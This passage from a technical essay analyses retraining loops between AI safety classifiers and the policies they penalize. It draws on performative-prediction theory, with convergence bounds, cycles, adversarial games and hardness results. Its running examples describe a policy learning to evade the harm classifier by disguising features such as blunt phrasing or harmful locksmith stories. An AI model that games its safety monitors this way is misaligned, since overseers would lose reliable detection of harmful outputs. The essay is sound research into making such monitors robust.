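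For the coin, γ is 2. Only the result of the toss responds to the forecast, and flipping the result changes the loss by at most 2 when θ is between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore 0.5, while the true distance is 0.133. Performative risk has a similar bound. If the loss changes by at most L_θ per unit change in θ, the stable classifier's risk is within 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ of the lowest possible.

For an optimized policy, substituting the earlier limit ε ≤ λRL/(2τ) gives the distance an upper bound of λRL·L_z/(γτ), which is too loose to be useful when the KL weight τ is very small. The bound also requires strong convexity, but the loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights.

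### When the stable classifier is the worst one

The bound can also be uninformative when every assumption holds. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the only stable classifier has the highest performative risk of all. In one dimension, the data consist of a single point at z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, where β, the smoothness of the loss, is the most that its slope in θ can change when the data move by one unit. The performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ², and retraining multiplies θ by ρ = εβ/γ each round.

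With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −1 and 1, the performative risk is −0.25θ², so the best classifiers are −1 and 1 and the worst is 0. If the developers start at θ = 1, the data are at 0.75. Retraining gives θ = 0.75, which lowers the loss on the current data from −0.25 to −0.28. Once they deploy it, the data move to 0.56 and the loss rises to −0.14. Each later round also lowers the loss on the current data, only for it to rise above its earlier level after deployment, and θ converges to 0.

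The same thing happens in this problem whenever ρ is between ½ and 1, where retraining provably settles. The gap between the stable classifier's performative risk and the best possible one grows without limit as the range of θ widens. If θ may range from −10 to 10, the best performative risk is −25, while the stable classifier's is still 0. The distance theorem remains true, but with θ between −1 and 1 it rules out no permitted classifier, because it allows a distance of 1.5 and all of them are within 1 of the stable one.

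Miller and colleagues built that loss for the purpose, but some of their other examples use an ordinary squared error. In one, the outputs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation εθ, and the loss is half the squared difference between the output and θ. Retraining reaches the stable value θ = μ in one round, however large ε is, because the mean stays at μ. But a larger θ makes the data noisier, which retraining does not take into account. With μ = ε = 1, the stable classifier has a performative risk of 0.5, twice that of the optimum at θ = 0.5. In a second example, every prediction comes true on average, so every model is stable, including very bad ones.

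In their experiments, the gap grows as the feedback gets stronger. In a simulated regression with ε = 0.01, methods that seek a stable point came close to the lowest performative risk. At ε = 100 they made no progress, and a method that first estimated how the data respond did much better. In the lending simulation, the stable-point methods were less accurate even at ε = 0.0001. That result is harder to interpret because an applicant's features then shift by only a ten-thousandth of the classifier's weights, so the stable and optimal classifiers should nearly coincide. Part of the difference may come from how quickly each method learns.

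A classifier can also pass stringent statistical tests on its own data and still have the highest possible error. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, considers an event whose probability is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. Perdomo's forecaster chooses at random between one half and a number just above it. Any test that varies continuously with the forecast finds almost no discrepancy between its forecasts and the outcomes. No alternative does noticeably better on the same data, so the forecaster is stable to within a tiny margin. Yet its average squared error is about 0.25, the highest that any forecast can produce in this problem, while forecasting 0 or 1 would give 0.01.

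A safety classifier can change the share of texts that are harmful, just as Perdomo's forecast changes the event it predicts, even though the classifier doesn't change any text's true label. If it gives all locksmith stories the same score, for example, the share of them that are harmful depends on that score. The score could match the observed share perfectly even though a different score would have led to far fewer harmful stories.

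### Why developers may still want stability

The first benefit of stability is that it ends needless retraining. An unstable classifier looks improvable on the data collected while it is deployed. A team that retrains by routine will replace it, collect and label new data, and find that the replacement looks improvable too. Farina and Perdomo motivate stability as a way to prevent this runaway loop of updates. If a classifier is optimal but unstable, like the flagging verdict above, the team has to protect it from routine retraining, which would otherwise replace it.

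Developers can also check stability using outputs already collected while the classifier was in force. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe training a new classifier on these outputs and seeing whether it does better than the current one. Farina and Perdomo's definition of stability allows a tolerance, so the current classifier passes if no alternative improves the loss by more than a chosen amount. For a safety classifier, the sample must include outputs that passed as well as those it blocked, and people or a trusted model must label both. Failing to find a better classifier does not prove stability, because the search may have been poor.

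Optimality is much harder to establish. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it requires comparing every possible classifier on the data each would induce, and those data normally appear only after deployment. Miller and colleagues note that general methods that try out nearby classifiers need a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of parameters, even when the performative risk is convex. For a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, that square is 3.6 × 10¹⁷. Miller and colleagues' two-stage method, which deploys random classifiers to learn the response and then optimizes against the estimate, needs far fewer samples. But its guarantee assumes that the data shift linearly with θ, and few operators would want to deploy random safety filters to users.

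Developers who train the policy themselves may be able to estimate the performative risk of many classifiers without deploying any of them. The formula for the optimal policy shows how a new classifier would reweight the reference policy's answers, so developers could label one sample of those answers and reuse it for each classifier. This should work when the KL weight is large, but when it is small, a handful of answers would determine nearly all of the estimate, and the sample might miss the answers that matter most.

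Even when a team can reach the optimum, it may prefer the stable classifier's scores. The stable coin forecaster correctly predicts 76.7%, while the optimal one predicts 90% when the true probability is 80%. Operators who set thresholds and staff who review flagged outputs need scores that match the actual probabilities. A classifier with calibrated scores can still have a high miss rate, so the team has to estimate that rate separately, which it can do with the same labelled sample.

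## When retraining settles

Retraining settles if any change in the classifier leads to a smaller change in its successor. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens under three premises, provided that their constants are favourable:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in θ. The slope of the average loss then grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum.
- The loss is β-jointly smooth. Its gradient with respect to θ changes by at most β when θ moves by one unit, and by at most β when the output z moves by one unit.
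- The distribution map is ε-sensitive.

Write G(θ) for the classifier that retraining produces from the data of classifier θ. Any two classifiers θ and θ′ then satisfy

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ · ‖θ − θ′‖, where ρ = εβ/γ

If the contraction number ρ is below 1, exactly one stable classifier exists. After t rounds of retraining, the current classifier's distance from the stable one is at most ρᵗ times the starting distance.

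### The proof

Let f and f′ give a classifier's average loss on the data induced by θ and θ′, respectively. Retraining on the data induced by θ gives the minimizer of f, and retraining on the data induced by θ′ gives the minimizer of f′. For simplicity, assume both minimizers lie in the interior of the permitted parameter range, so the gradient of each function is zero at its minimizer.

The gradient of f′ is zero at G(θ′). The gradient of f there averages the same function of z over a different distribution. By joint smoothness, that function changes by at most β per unit of distance between outputs, and by ε-sensitivity, the two distributions are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart. So the gradient of f at G(θ′) has length at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.

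Because f is strongly convex, its gradient at G(θ′) has length at least γ times the distance from G(θ′) to the minimizer of f, which is G(θ). That length is also at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖, so γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the result.

The rest follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem, under which a map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1 leaves exactly one point unchanged. Here that point is the stable classifier, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ.

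A ρ just below 1 is of little practical use. Developers need 7 rounds to be sure of removing 99% of the initial distance at ρ = 0.5, 44 rounds at ρ = 0.9 and 459 rounds at ρ = 0.99. Sangfor's guardrail went through six rounds, which at ρ = 0.9 could leave 53% of the distance.

### A loop with one feature

Suppose the car assistant's classifier relies on a single surface feature, such as blunt phrasing, and gives it the weight θ. Let z be the weight that the current data justify, and let the loss be ½(θ − z)². While the classifier ignores bluntness, blunt answers are a good sign of harm and z is 1. As the classifier puts more weight on bluntness, the policy learns to avoid it, and bluntness becomes less informative:

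z = 1 − κθ

Retraining sets the next θ to the current z. Both β and γ are 1 for this loss and ε is κ, so ρ = κ. The table shows the weight after each round, starting from 0.

| κ | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | Tends to 2/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Alternates |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −1.625 | Diverges |

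At κ = 0.5, each round overshoots the stable weight by half as much as the round before. At κ = 1.5, each overshoot is larger than the last, and by round 2 the classifier counts bluntness as evidence that an output is safe.

A stable weight, 1/(1 + κ), exists in all three rows. For κ = 1.5 it is 0.4, which is also optimal because the loss there is zero. But a classifier that starts at 0.41 moves to 0.385, then to 0.4225, and gets further from 0.4 with each retraining. Retraining therefore may not reach a good stable classifier even when one exists.

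Perdomo and colleagues use the mirror image of this loop, z = 1 + κθ, to show that the threshold ρ = 1 cannot be improved without further assumptions. When κ is 1 or more, the weight in that loop diverges in one direction instead of overshooting. The theorem treats both cases alike because ε measures the size of the response but not its direction. This makes the theorem general but pessimistic about loops where the policy mostly avoids whatever the classifier penalizes.

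### Whether a safety classifier meets the premises

Some safety classifiers meet the premise of strong convexity. For example, a developer can freeze a language model, use its internal representation of a text as features, and train only a logistic regression on them, with a penalty on large weights that makes the loss strongly convex. A guard model whose billions of weights are all trained doesn't meet the premise.

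Convexity alone doesn't guarantee that retraining settles, even against a policy that barely responds to the classifier. Perdomo and colleagues consider the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, the data at y = εθ, and β and ε positive. If θ starts positive, so is y, and retraining moves θ to −1, where the loss is lowest. That makes y negative, so the next round moves θ to 1. Retraining jumps between these extremes forever, however small ε is, because the loss has no curvature in θ and a slight shift in the data can move its minimum from one extreme to the other.

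Joint smoothness is easier to satisfy. The logistic loss is smooth when the features are bounded, but the hinge loss is not, because it has a kink. Perdomo and colleagues construct a retraining loop with a hinge-type loss that alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε), where ε is the strength of the response, so a weaker response makes the jumps larger.

The third premise, finite sensitivity, can hold for a KL-penalized policy with a graded score, but it may fail with a blocking threshold or outside users.

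The theorem also assumes that retraining uses the whole distribution D(θ), but developers have only a finite sample. Perdomo and colleagues extend the result to samples, but the extension requires ρ below ½ and guarantees only that the classifier will come within a small distance r of the stable point and remain near it. The required sample size grows as (1/(εr))ᵐ, where m is the number of dimensions of the data. With εr = 0.1 and ten dimensions, this is 10 billion examples, up to a constant factor. The internal representation of a text usually has hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

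The premises are sufficient but not necessary, and retraining has settled in simulations that didn't meet them. In their lending simulation, Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 applicants, who could alter 3 of their 10 features. The weight penalty made γ about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the theorem covered no value of ε above about 0.027. Of the values they tried, only 0.01 was low enough. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. A variant that took a single gradient step per round also converged for small ε, although none of those runs met the condition under which Perdomo and colleagues had proved that it converges.

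### A sufficient KL weight

For an optimized policy, the bound ε ≤ λRL/(2τ) from the earlier section turns the condition ρ < 1 into a condition on the KL weight:

τ > λRLβ/(2γ)

If the classifier meets the other premises and the policy reaches its optimum, any τ above this value guarantees that retraining settles.

The small λ/τ needed for this guarantee also weakens the penalty. For scores between 0 and 1, the penalty reduces a harmful answer's relative odds by a factor of at most exp(λ/τ). If R and L are both 1, the best case is β = γ, since β can't be smaller than γ. Even then, τ must exceed λ/2, which keeps the factor below e², or about 7.4. Developers who wanted a factor of 1,000 couldn't get close to it. With the β and γ of the lending simulation, τ must exceed 18λ, and the penalty reduces the relative odds of a harmful answer by at most about 5%.

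A large τ also makes the policy less useful. If rewards span an interval of length 1, their variance is at most ¼, so training on the reward alone can raise the average reward by at most 1/(4τ). At τ = 18 this limit is 0.014, and the assistant would answer almost exactly as it did before training.

Developers can protect usefulness by lowering λ instead, because the condition limits only the ratio λ/τ. With λ = 0.01, a KL weight of 0.18 is enough, and the policy can pursue the reward fairly freely. But the penalty still reduces the odds of a harmful answer by only about 5%, so the classifier has to rely almost entirely on blocking outputs after they are written. If the policy then learns from what gets blocked, it again responds abruptly to a threshold.

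Rescaling the parameters doesn't help either, because doubling θ halves ε but leaves εβ/γ unchanged (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020, *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*).

Since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, developers may reasonably start with a smaller τ and track how much the classifier changes in each round of retraining. If each change is larger than the one before, ρ must be at least 1, unless noise in sampling or training explains the growth. Shrinking changes are encouraging, but they don't prove that ρ is below 1, because the theorem concerns all pairs of classifiers and the developers have seen only a few.

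### Smaller steps and less frequent deployment

Full retraining fits the classifier completely to the latest data, which is why the loop with κ = 1.5 overshoots and diverges. Developers can instead take one gradient step per round, which moves the classifier only part of the way to that fit. With a step size of 0.2, the weight in the same loop goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and approaches the stable value of 0.4.

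Small steps help in this loop because the policy's response opposes the change in the classifier. If the data instead followed z = 1 + 1.5θ, smaller steps would only slow the divergence. A general theorem has to cover both cases, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that gradient steps have the same threshold as full retraining. With a suitable step size, gradient steps converge whenever ρ is below 1. When ρ is 1 or more, they can fail for every choice of step sizes. Perdomo and colleagues had proved convergence only for ε below, at best, γ/(β + γ), and had asked whether the gap between this limit and the one for full retraining was real. Gradient steps can also be slow. For β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the proved upper bound on the number of rounds is ten times higher than for full retraining.

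Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also distinguish updating a classifier from deploying it, since only deployment changes the data. In greedy deployment, the learner deploys the classifier after each gradient step, which uses a single example. In lazy deployment, it takes many steps on data from the same deployed classifier before replacing it. Both methods converge when ρ is below 1, and the number of examples they need does not grow exponentially with the dimension of the data.

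Under greedy deployment, the expected squared distance from the stable classifier falls in proportion to 1/k after k deployments. The rate depends on γ − εβ rather than the usual strong convexity γ, so progress becomes very slow as ρ approaches 1. Lazy deployment approximates full retraining and avoids much of this slowdown. If the number of examples between deployments grows as kᵃ, the squared distance falls roughly as 1/kᵃ. Reducing the squared distance to 0.01 takes on the order of 100 examples and 100 deployments with greedy deployment. With lazy deployment and a = 2, it takes on the order of 1,000 examples but only 10 deployments.

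Lazy deployment is the natural choice for a safety classifier when developers must retrain the policy after every deployment, because a hundred policy training runs would normally cost far more than 900 extra labels. Greedy deployment makes more sense for a filter that faces outside users, if operators can update it cheaply and label outputs as they arrive.

The experiments support this trade-off. In one, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had the learner estimate the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 and true mean 10 + εθ, where θ is the deployed estimate. They tested ε = 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Greedy deployment worked better when ε was well below the threshold of 1, and lazy deployment worked better when feedback was strong. Deploying less often slowed the early rounds but gave better results in the long run.

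In the lending simulation, where γ/β was about 0.01, greedy deployment was preferable at ε = 0.001. At ε = 100, lazy deployment did much better, and it improved further when the number of examples collected between deployments grew faster. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found the stable classifier by running full retraining until it converged, so retraining apparently settles even at ε = 100, about 10,000 times the proved limit. A simulation with a few features is very different from a language model, but the result shows how conservative the theorem can be.

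All these guarantees assume that the stable classifier doesn't change. It does change if users start asking about gambling or a new keyless entry system for reasons unrelated to the filter. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies data that shift both in response to the classifier and for outside reasons. It bounds the learner's regret, which is its accumulated shortfall relative to each round's stable classifier. For lazy deployment, the bound includes the total distance that the stable classifier moves. If outside change slows quickly enough, the average shortfall approaches zero. If new topics keep arriving at a steady rate, the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds and no longer guarantees this.

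### Neural networks

A neural network's loss is often convex in its predictions, even though it is rarely convex in its weights. For example, the squared error ½(prediction − label)² is strongly convex in the prediction, whatever network produced it. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) use this property to prove a convergence theorem for retraining. They also let the data depend on the classifier's predictions rather than its weights, which suits safety filters because two networks with different weights but identical scores give a policy the same incentives.

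In exchange, they need a stricter limit on how the data respond. They measure the shift with the χ² divergence, which squares the relative change in each output's probability and averages the result. Sensitivity ε now means that this divergence is at most ε times the average squared difference between two classifiers' predictions. A constant C limits how many times rarer any kind of output can become than in the base data, the data before any classifier is deployed. If M is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to a prediction, and γ is its strong convexity in the prediction, each round multiplies the distance between predictions by at most

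√(Cε) · M/γ

If this factor is below 1, the predictions converge to those of a unique stable classifier. The result requires the average of any two permitted classifiers to be permitted too, which isn't generally true of networks of a fixed size. The theorem for networks uses squared error, doubles the factor, and guarantees only that retraining reaches a neighbourhood of the stable predictions. The neighbourhood is small if the network can closely approximate the best predictor for each round's data. Mofakhami and colleagues also show that Wasserstein-1 sensitivity is too weak for this theorem by giving an example of a loop that alternates between two models for any ε.

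The experiment imitates social media users whose posts a filter rejects. The classifier, a two-layer network with six hidden units, rejects each applicant in the lending data with a probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant δ. Rejected applicants then draw new values for their alterable features from another applicant. The theorem guarantees convergence to the neighbourhood if δ exceeds 0.67, and the runs at δ = 0.7 and 0.9 did converge. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units also converged at these values. The theorem does not cover the runs at δ = 0.1 and 0.4.

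But δ is also the lowest rejection rate, so the guarantee applies only if the filter rejects more than two thirds of even the most innocent cases, which no usable safety filter would do. The simulated applicants are also weak adversaries because they replace their features at random instead of searching for values that the classifier will accept.

The theorem is more informative about a KL-penalized policy. Such a policy never produces an answer that the reference policy could not, so the χ² divergence stays finite. The following application of the theorem is not a published result. It assumes scores between 0 and 1, squared error (so M and γ are both 1), a policy at its exact optimum, and base data from the policy trained without the harm penalty. If q = λ/τ, the penalty can make no answer more than e^q times rarer, so C = e^q. Bounding the weights exp(−q · score) and their normalizing constants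 in the same way gives ε ≤ q²e^(5q). The factor for networks is then at most 2q·e^(3q), which is below 1 when τ is above about 4.2λ.

Unlike the earlier condition on τ, this one doesn't involve L. But at τ = 4.2λ the penalty reduces a harmful answer's odds by a factor of only 1.27. Both theorems therefore guarantee convergence mainly where the classifier has little influence on the policy. A better proof of the general theorems would do little to change this, because *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) adds a new bound for retraining on the latest data alone and proves that the new and existing bounds are tight. A better guarantee would have to use more specific facts about how policies respond.

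### Which features retraining comes to rely on

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, obtains convergence under strong feedback by assuming a specific form of response. When predictor h is in force, the average label for input x is

a · f*(x) + b · h(x)

Suppose the expected label is a·f* + b·h, where h is the current predictor, f* is the stable signal that doesn't depend on the predictor, and b is the strength of the feedback. Hardt retrains with a squared loss plus a penalty of g times the squared prediction, so the next predictor is (a·f* + b·h)/(1 + g). Retraining converges from every starting point exactly when |b| is below 1 + g, and the limit is a multiple of f*. A large enough g therefore makes retraining converge for any fixed b.

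The κ loop has the same form, with a stable signal of 1 and b = −κ. For κ = 1.5, the sequence diverges without a penalty. A penalty of g = 1 changes it to 0, 0.5, 0.125, 0.406, 0.195 and so on, which converges to 0.286. This limit is lower than the original loss's stable weight of 0.4 because the penalty shrinks every prediction. If b is the same for all inputs, the shrinkage preserves the ranking of the inputs, and developers can correct the scale afterwards.

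Developers may be able to calculate the stable weight before retraining converges. In Hardt's model, three successive predictors are enough to find the strength of the feedback, b. The diverging loop begins with weights of 0, 1 and −0.5, so its changes are 1 and −1.5. Their ratio gives b = −1.5, and the stable weight is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. Sampling noise, or a response that varies from round to round, would make the estimate less reliable.

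Policies can drop some features more easily than others, so feedback can vary between inputs, a case Hardt also covers. The settled prediction for an input is then its stable signal divided by 1 + g − b. Suppose two kinds of answer have the same stable signal of 1, but the policy can easily disguise one (b = −1.5) and can't disguise the other (b = 0). With g = 1, their settled scores are 0.286 and 0.5. Retraining thus makes the classifier rely relatively more on signs of harm that the policy can't disguise. This is encouraging, but the ranking now reflects how easy each sign is to avoid as well as how strongly it indicates harm.

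If the classifier can detect everything that makes a text harmful, a text's label doesn't depend on the classifier, so b is 0. Without a penalty, retraining then reaches the stable signal in one round, however far the policy moves, as long as every kind of text still appears in the data. Hardt's result allows any change in input frequencies that meets this condition. On this account, a safety classifier's loop is hard to settle because the classifier is too small to tell harmful texts from harmless ones, or because some kinds of text almost vanish from the sample. A larger classifier and broader sampling might then help more than a higher KL weight.

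One of Hardt's theorems requires no penalty. If developers rescale the predictor to a fixed size after each round, its direction converges to that of f* under positive feedback of any strength, unless it starts in exactly the opposite direction. For example, if an item's display ranking determines 90% of its clicks and its quality only 10%, retraining still ends up ranking by quality. However, a safety classifier usually faces negative feedback, and then the rescaled predictor may not converge. With a = 1 and b = −1.5, a predictor that starts at f* moves to −0.5f*, which rescaling turns into −f*. The next round returns it to f*, so the classifier keeps alternating between the correct ranking and its reverse.

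Hardt offers proofs but no experiments, so we don't yet know how closely real policies follow this form of response. The stable signal can also be something other than harm. If labellers consistently mistake locksmith stories for harmless memoirs, that mistake doesn't depend on the classifier either, so retraining converges to it just as reliably.

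## When retraining cycles

Retraining enters a cycle when the classifier changes and later returns to an earlier version, so that θₜ₊ₖ = θₜ for some k ≥ 2 while θₜ₊₁ ≠ θₜ. The smallest such k is the period. If the training data depend only on the current classifier, the cycle then repeats forever, because the same classifier leads to the same data and so to the same next classifier. If the policy carries its history from round to round, the cycle is sure to repeat only if the policy also returns to its earlier state.

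Retraining cannot cycle when the contraction number ρ is below 1, because each change in the classifier is then smaller than the last, whereas the changes around a cycle must return to their original size. When ρ is 1 or more, retraining may cycle but does not have to. Cycles can occur even when the policy and the classifier take turns learning, and both cycles and chaos can occur when they learn simultaneously.

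### Telling a cycle from slow convergence and noise

Over a few rounds, slow convergence can look just like a cycle. In the one-feature loop with κ = 0.9, the weight goes 0, 1, 0.1, 0.91, 0.18, 0.84, although it eventually settles at 0.53. Comparing the sizes of successive changes helps tell the two apart. In this loop each change is 10% smaller than the last, while in a cycle of period 2 all changes are the same size. This test works better than comparing each classifier with the one two rounds earlier, because those two are close in either case. But at κ = 0.99 the changes shrink by only 1% per round, which a team with six rounds of data would probably miss.

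Noise makes the test harder because it can sustain an oscillation that would otherwise die out. Suppose random labelling and sampling errors shift each retrained weight by an amount with standard deviation σ. At κ = 0.9, the weight then fluctuates indefinitely around 0.53 with a standard deviation of about 2.3σ, usually landing on opposite sides of that value in successive rounds.

Developers can separate noise from a true cycle by collecting more data. If σ comes from sampling, using four times as many labelled outputs halves the swings caused by noise, but a true cycle keeps its size. Developers can also train two classifiers on separate samples from the same round, and the difference between them shows how much movement noise alone would cause. For neural networks, comparing scores on a fixed set of outputs makes more sense than comparing weights for all these measurements.

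### Alternation between two classifiers

The simplest cycle comes from a policy that responds to a threshold. To apply the threshold example by Perdomo and colleagues to the car assistant, suppose the classifier gives every locksmith story the same harm score θ, between 0 and 1, and is trained with squared loss. While θ is below one half, the policy writes only harmful stories. Once θ reaches one half, the policy writes only harmless ones.

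Retraining sets the score to the average label in the latest data. If the score starts at 0, the policy writes only harmful stories, so the next score is 1. The policy then writes only harmless stories, so the score returns to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. No score is stable, because the policy always writes either all harmful or all harmless stories. The next score is therefore always 1 or 0, and each of these leads to the other.

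Each retrained classifier has zero loss on its training data and a loss of 1, the maximum, on the data that results from deploying it. A team that tests each new classifier only on the data just collected would therefore see perfect results every round. A score of one half is performatively optimal, with a loss of 0.25, but retraining would move away from it after one round.

A loop can also cycle when a stable classifier exists, as a small change to the example shows. If the share of harmful stories falls in a straight line from 1 at a score of 0.4 to 0 at a score of 0.6, a score of 0.5 is stable, because half the stories are harmful at that score. But ρ is 5, so each round multiplies a small error by 5. Starting from 0.49, the score goes to 0.55, 0.25, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the loop ends up in the same cycle as before. Smaller retraining steps could bring this loop to 0.5, but they couldn't stabilize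 the original example or the locksmith region where a miss counted 20 times as much as a false alarm, because neither has a stable score.

When Perdomo and colleagues reran their lending simulation with only two features, both of which applicants could alter, the classifiers also oscillated at a large ε and never converged.

### A weak feature that changes sign

Real classifiers combine many features, and an adversary can reverse some of them more easily than others. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that this difference can prevent retraining from converging, even for a linear classifier.

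In their game, the label y is 1 or −1, which can stand for harmful and harmless. Each feature has an average of μ in one class and −μ in the other, and the features are independent given the label. The classifier predicts the label from the sign of a weighted sum of the features. The adversary may change every feature of every example by up to a budget B. A feature is weak, or non-robust, if B is at least |μ|, so that the adversary can push its average across zero. In each round, the adversary finds the worst permitted changes for the current classifier. The defender then retrains on the changed examples alone, with a hinge loss and a penalty on large weights.

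A weak feature with μ = 0.01 averages 0.01 in harmful examples and −0.01 in harmless ones. If its weight is positive, an adversary with a budget of 0.02 lowers the feature by 0.02 in harmful examples and raises it by 0.02 in harmless ones, so the averages become −0.01 and 0.01. The feature predicts the label as well as before, but in the opposite direction, so retraining gives it a negative weight. The adversary then shifts the original values in the opposite directions, the averages become 0.03 and −0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of a weak feature can never keep the same sign from one round to the next, although it may become zero.

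When a weight changes sign, it moves by at least its own size. The squared distance between successive classifiers is therefore at least the sum of the squared weights on weak features. The classifier can still converge while these weights alternate in sign, but only if they shrink towards zero, so that it no longer relies on weak features.

Balcan and colleagues give conditions under which retraining never converges. Suppose one strong feature matches the label with probability p, and many weak features each carry a little information. The conditions are that B exceeds 2μ for every weak feature, the weak features' variances are bounded, the number of weak features and the penalty on large weights are both big enough, and the strong feature is unreliable enough that the weak ones are still useful. Each retraining picks up the weak features again because together they can be more accurate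 than the strong one.

Under these conditions the game must end in an exact cycle, although Balcan and colleagues don't state this. The adversary's changes depend only on the signs of the weights, and each set of changed data leads to exactly one retrained classifier. There are finitely many sign patterns, so one must eventually recur, and the sequence repeats from there. The cycle could be very long, however.

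The convergence theorem for ρ < 1 does not apply to this game. The hinge loss isn't smooth, and the adversary's response has no finite sensitivity because its changes jump by 2B when a classifier weight crosses zero. A KL-penalized policy would respond only slightly to a very small classifier weight, so retraining could converge. With a low KL coefficient τ, however, the policy's response would come close to the adversary's jump.

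The adversary in the game also makes harmless examples look harmful, which a policy seeking a low harm score has no reason to do. If the adversary disguises only the harmful examples, the same reasoning shows that the feature changes direction when B exceeds 2μ instead of μ. With μ = 0.01 and B = 0.02, harmful and harmless examples would then have the same average, and the feature would become useless. With a larger budget, the adversary can still make the feature's sign alternate.

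### A robust equilibrium that retraining misses

The game nonetheless has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. At this equilibrium, the adversary moves each weak feature just far enough to bring its average to zero in both classes. The feature then carries no useful information, so the defender gives it a weight of zero. The adversary has no reason to move the feature further, because changes to a feature with zero weight don't affect the loss. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all the weak features.

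Retraining doesn't reach this equilibrium because the adversary always uses its full budget, which turns a useless feature into an informative one. Even starting at the equilibrium classifier may not help. Once a weak feature has zero weight, the adversary neither gains nor loses by moving it, and Balcan and colleagues' formula for the worst-case change leaves the feature unchanged. Its original average then reappears in the data, and the next retraining can use the feature again. The equilibrium holds only if the adversary keeps hiding a feature that the classifier ignores, and few real policies would have a reason to do so.

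The defender can avoid the problem by anticipating the adversary. For a linear classifier, the worst-case change has a simple formula, so the defender can insert it into the loss and minimize the result directly. This method searches for the performatively optimal classifier, which in this game is also the equilibrium one. Balcan and colleagues compared it with ordinary retraining on artificial data and on images of handwritten 0s and 1s. The artificial data had 2,000 weak features with μ = 0.01 and a strong feature that was right 70% of the time, and the adversary's budget was 0.02.

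| Measure | Retraining on the latest attacks | Anticipating the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, accuracy without an attack | 100% | 70% |
| Artificial data, accuracy under the worst attack | 0% | 70% |
| Digits, typical change in the weights per round | About 0.3 | Roughly a third of that |
| Digits, accuracy under attack at round 10 | About 20% | About 80% |
| Digits, accuracy under attack with a budget 1.5 times as large | 0% | About 50% |

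On the artificial data, ordinary retraining produced a classifier that labeled every unaltered example correctly, but an adversary could change its output on all of them. The robust classifier is 70% accurate because it relies on the strong feature, which is correct 70% of the time, and ignores the weak features, which the adversary can reverse. For a safety classifier, this could mean more false alarms on ordinary outputs in exchange for fewer disguised harmful outputs going undetected.

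The experiments also suggest that fitting the latest attacks less closely helps. When the digit classifier took one gradient step per round, ordinary retraining was about as robust as the anticipating method. Taking two steps instead of one cut its accuracy under attack by 10 percentage points, and taking three cut it by almost 20. This agrees with the earlier finding that small steps help when the response opposes the classifier's change. However, a gap in accuracy doesn't prove a cycle, and the digit classifier's weights fluctuated without visibly repeating. The theorem assumes that both sides find their exact best response every round, which training a language model doesn't achieve.

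### How hard a stable classifier is to find

Retraining can cycle around a stable classifier without reaching it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, January 2026) proves that finding a stable classifier by any procedure is computationally hard in the worst case as soon as ρ exceeds 1 by a small amount.

A classifier is η-stable, for a tolerance η, if, judging by the slope of the loss on its own data, moving to any other permitted classifier would lower the loss by at most η. The result holds even for the squared loss ½‖θ − z‖² and an affine shift, where the data sit at z = Aθ + c for a fixed matrix A and vector c. This setup extends the one-feature loop to many parameters, each confined between 0 and 1. Both β and γ are 1, so ρ is the largest factor by which A can stretch the difference between two classifiers.

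Finding an η-stable classifier in such loops is PPAD-complete even when ρ is at most 1 + η/0.0147. With a tolerance of 0.001, for example, hard cases appear by ρ = 1.07. PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by a particular argument, which can be illustrated with a huge network of one-way roads. Every junction has at most one road in and one road out, so a route that begins at a known junction must end somewhere. The task is to find an end. You can follow the route, but it may pass through exponentially many junctions. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is also PPAD-complete. No known algorithm solves these problems in polynomial time (time that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size), and most researchers doubt that one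 exists, although they haven't proved it.

The proof recasts a known hard problem as a retraining loop. The problem is, given a function F, to find a point x at which no permitted move lowers a certain score, calculated from F(x), by more than η′. Anagnostides and colleagues place the data at x − (η/η′)·F(x) when classifier x is deployed. The slope of the squared loss is then (η/η′)·F(x), so an η-stable classifier solves the original problem. When η is much smaller than η′, the data are almost exactly at x, which is why ρ can be so close to 1.

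Without limits on the parameters, a computer could find a stable classifier quickly by solving the linear equations θ = Aθ + c. The limits make the problem hard. Each parameter may be at 0, at 1 or in between, and the number of combinations of these cases grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The problem stays hard even when the policy, and therefore A and c, are fully known.

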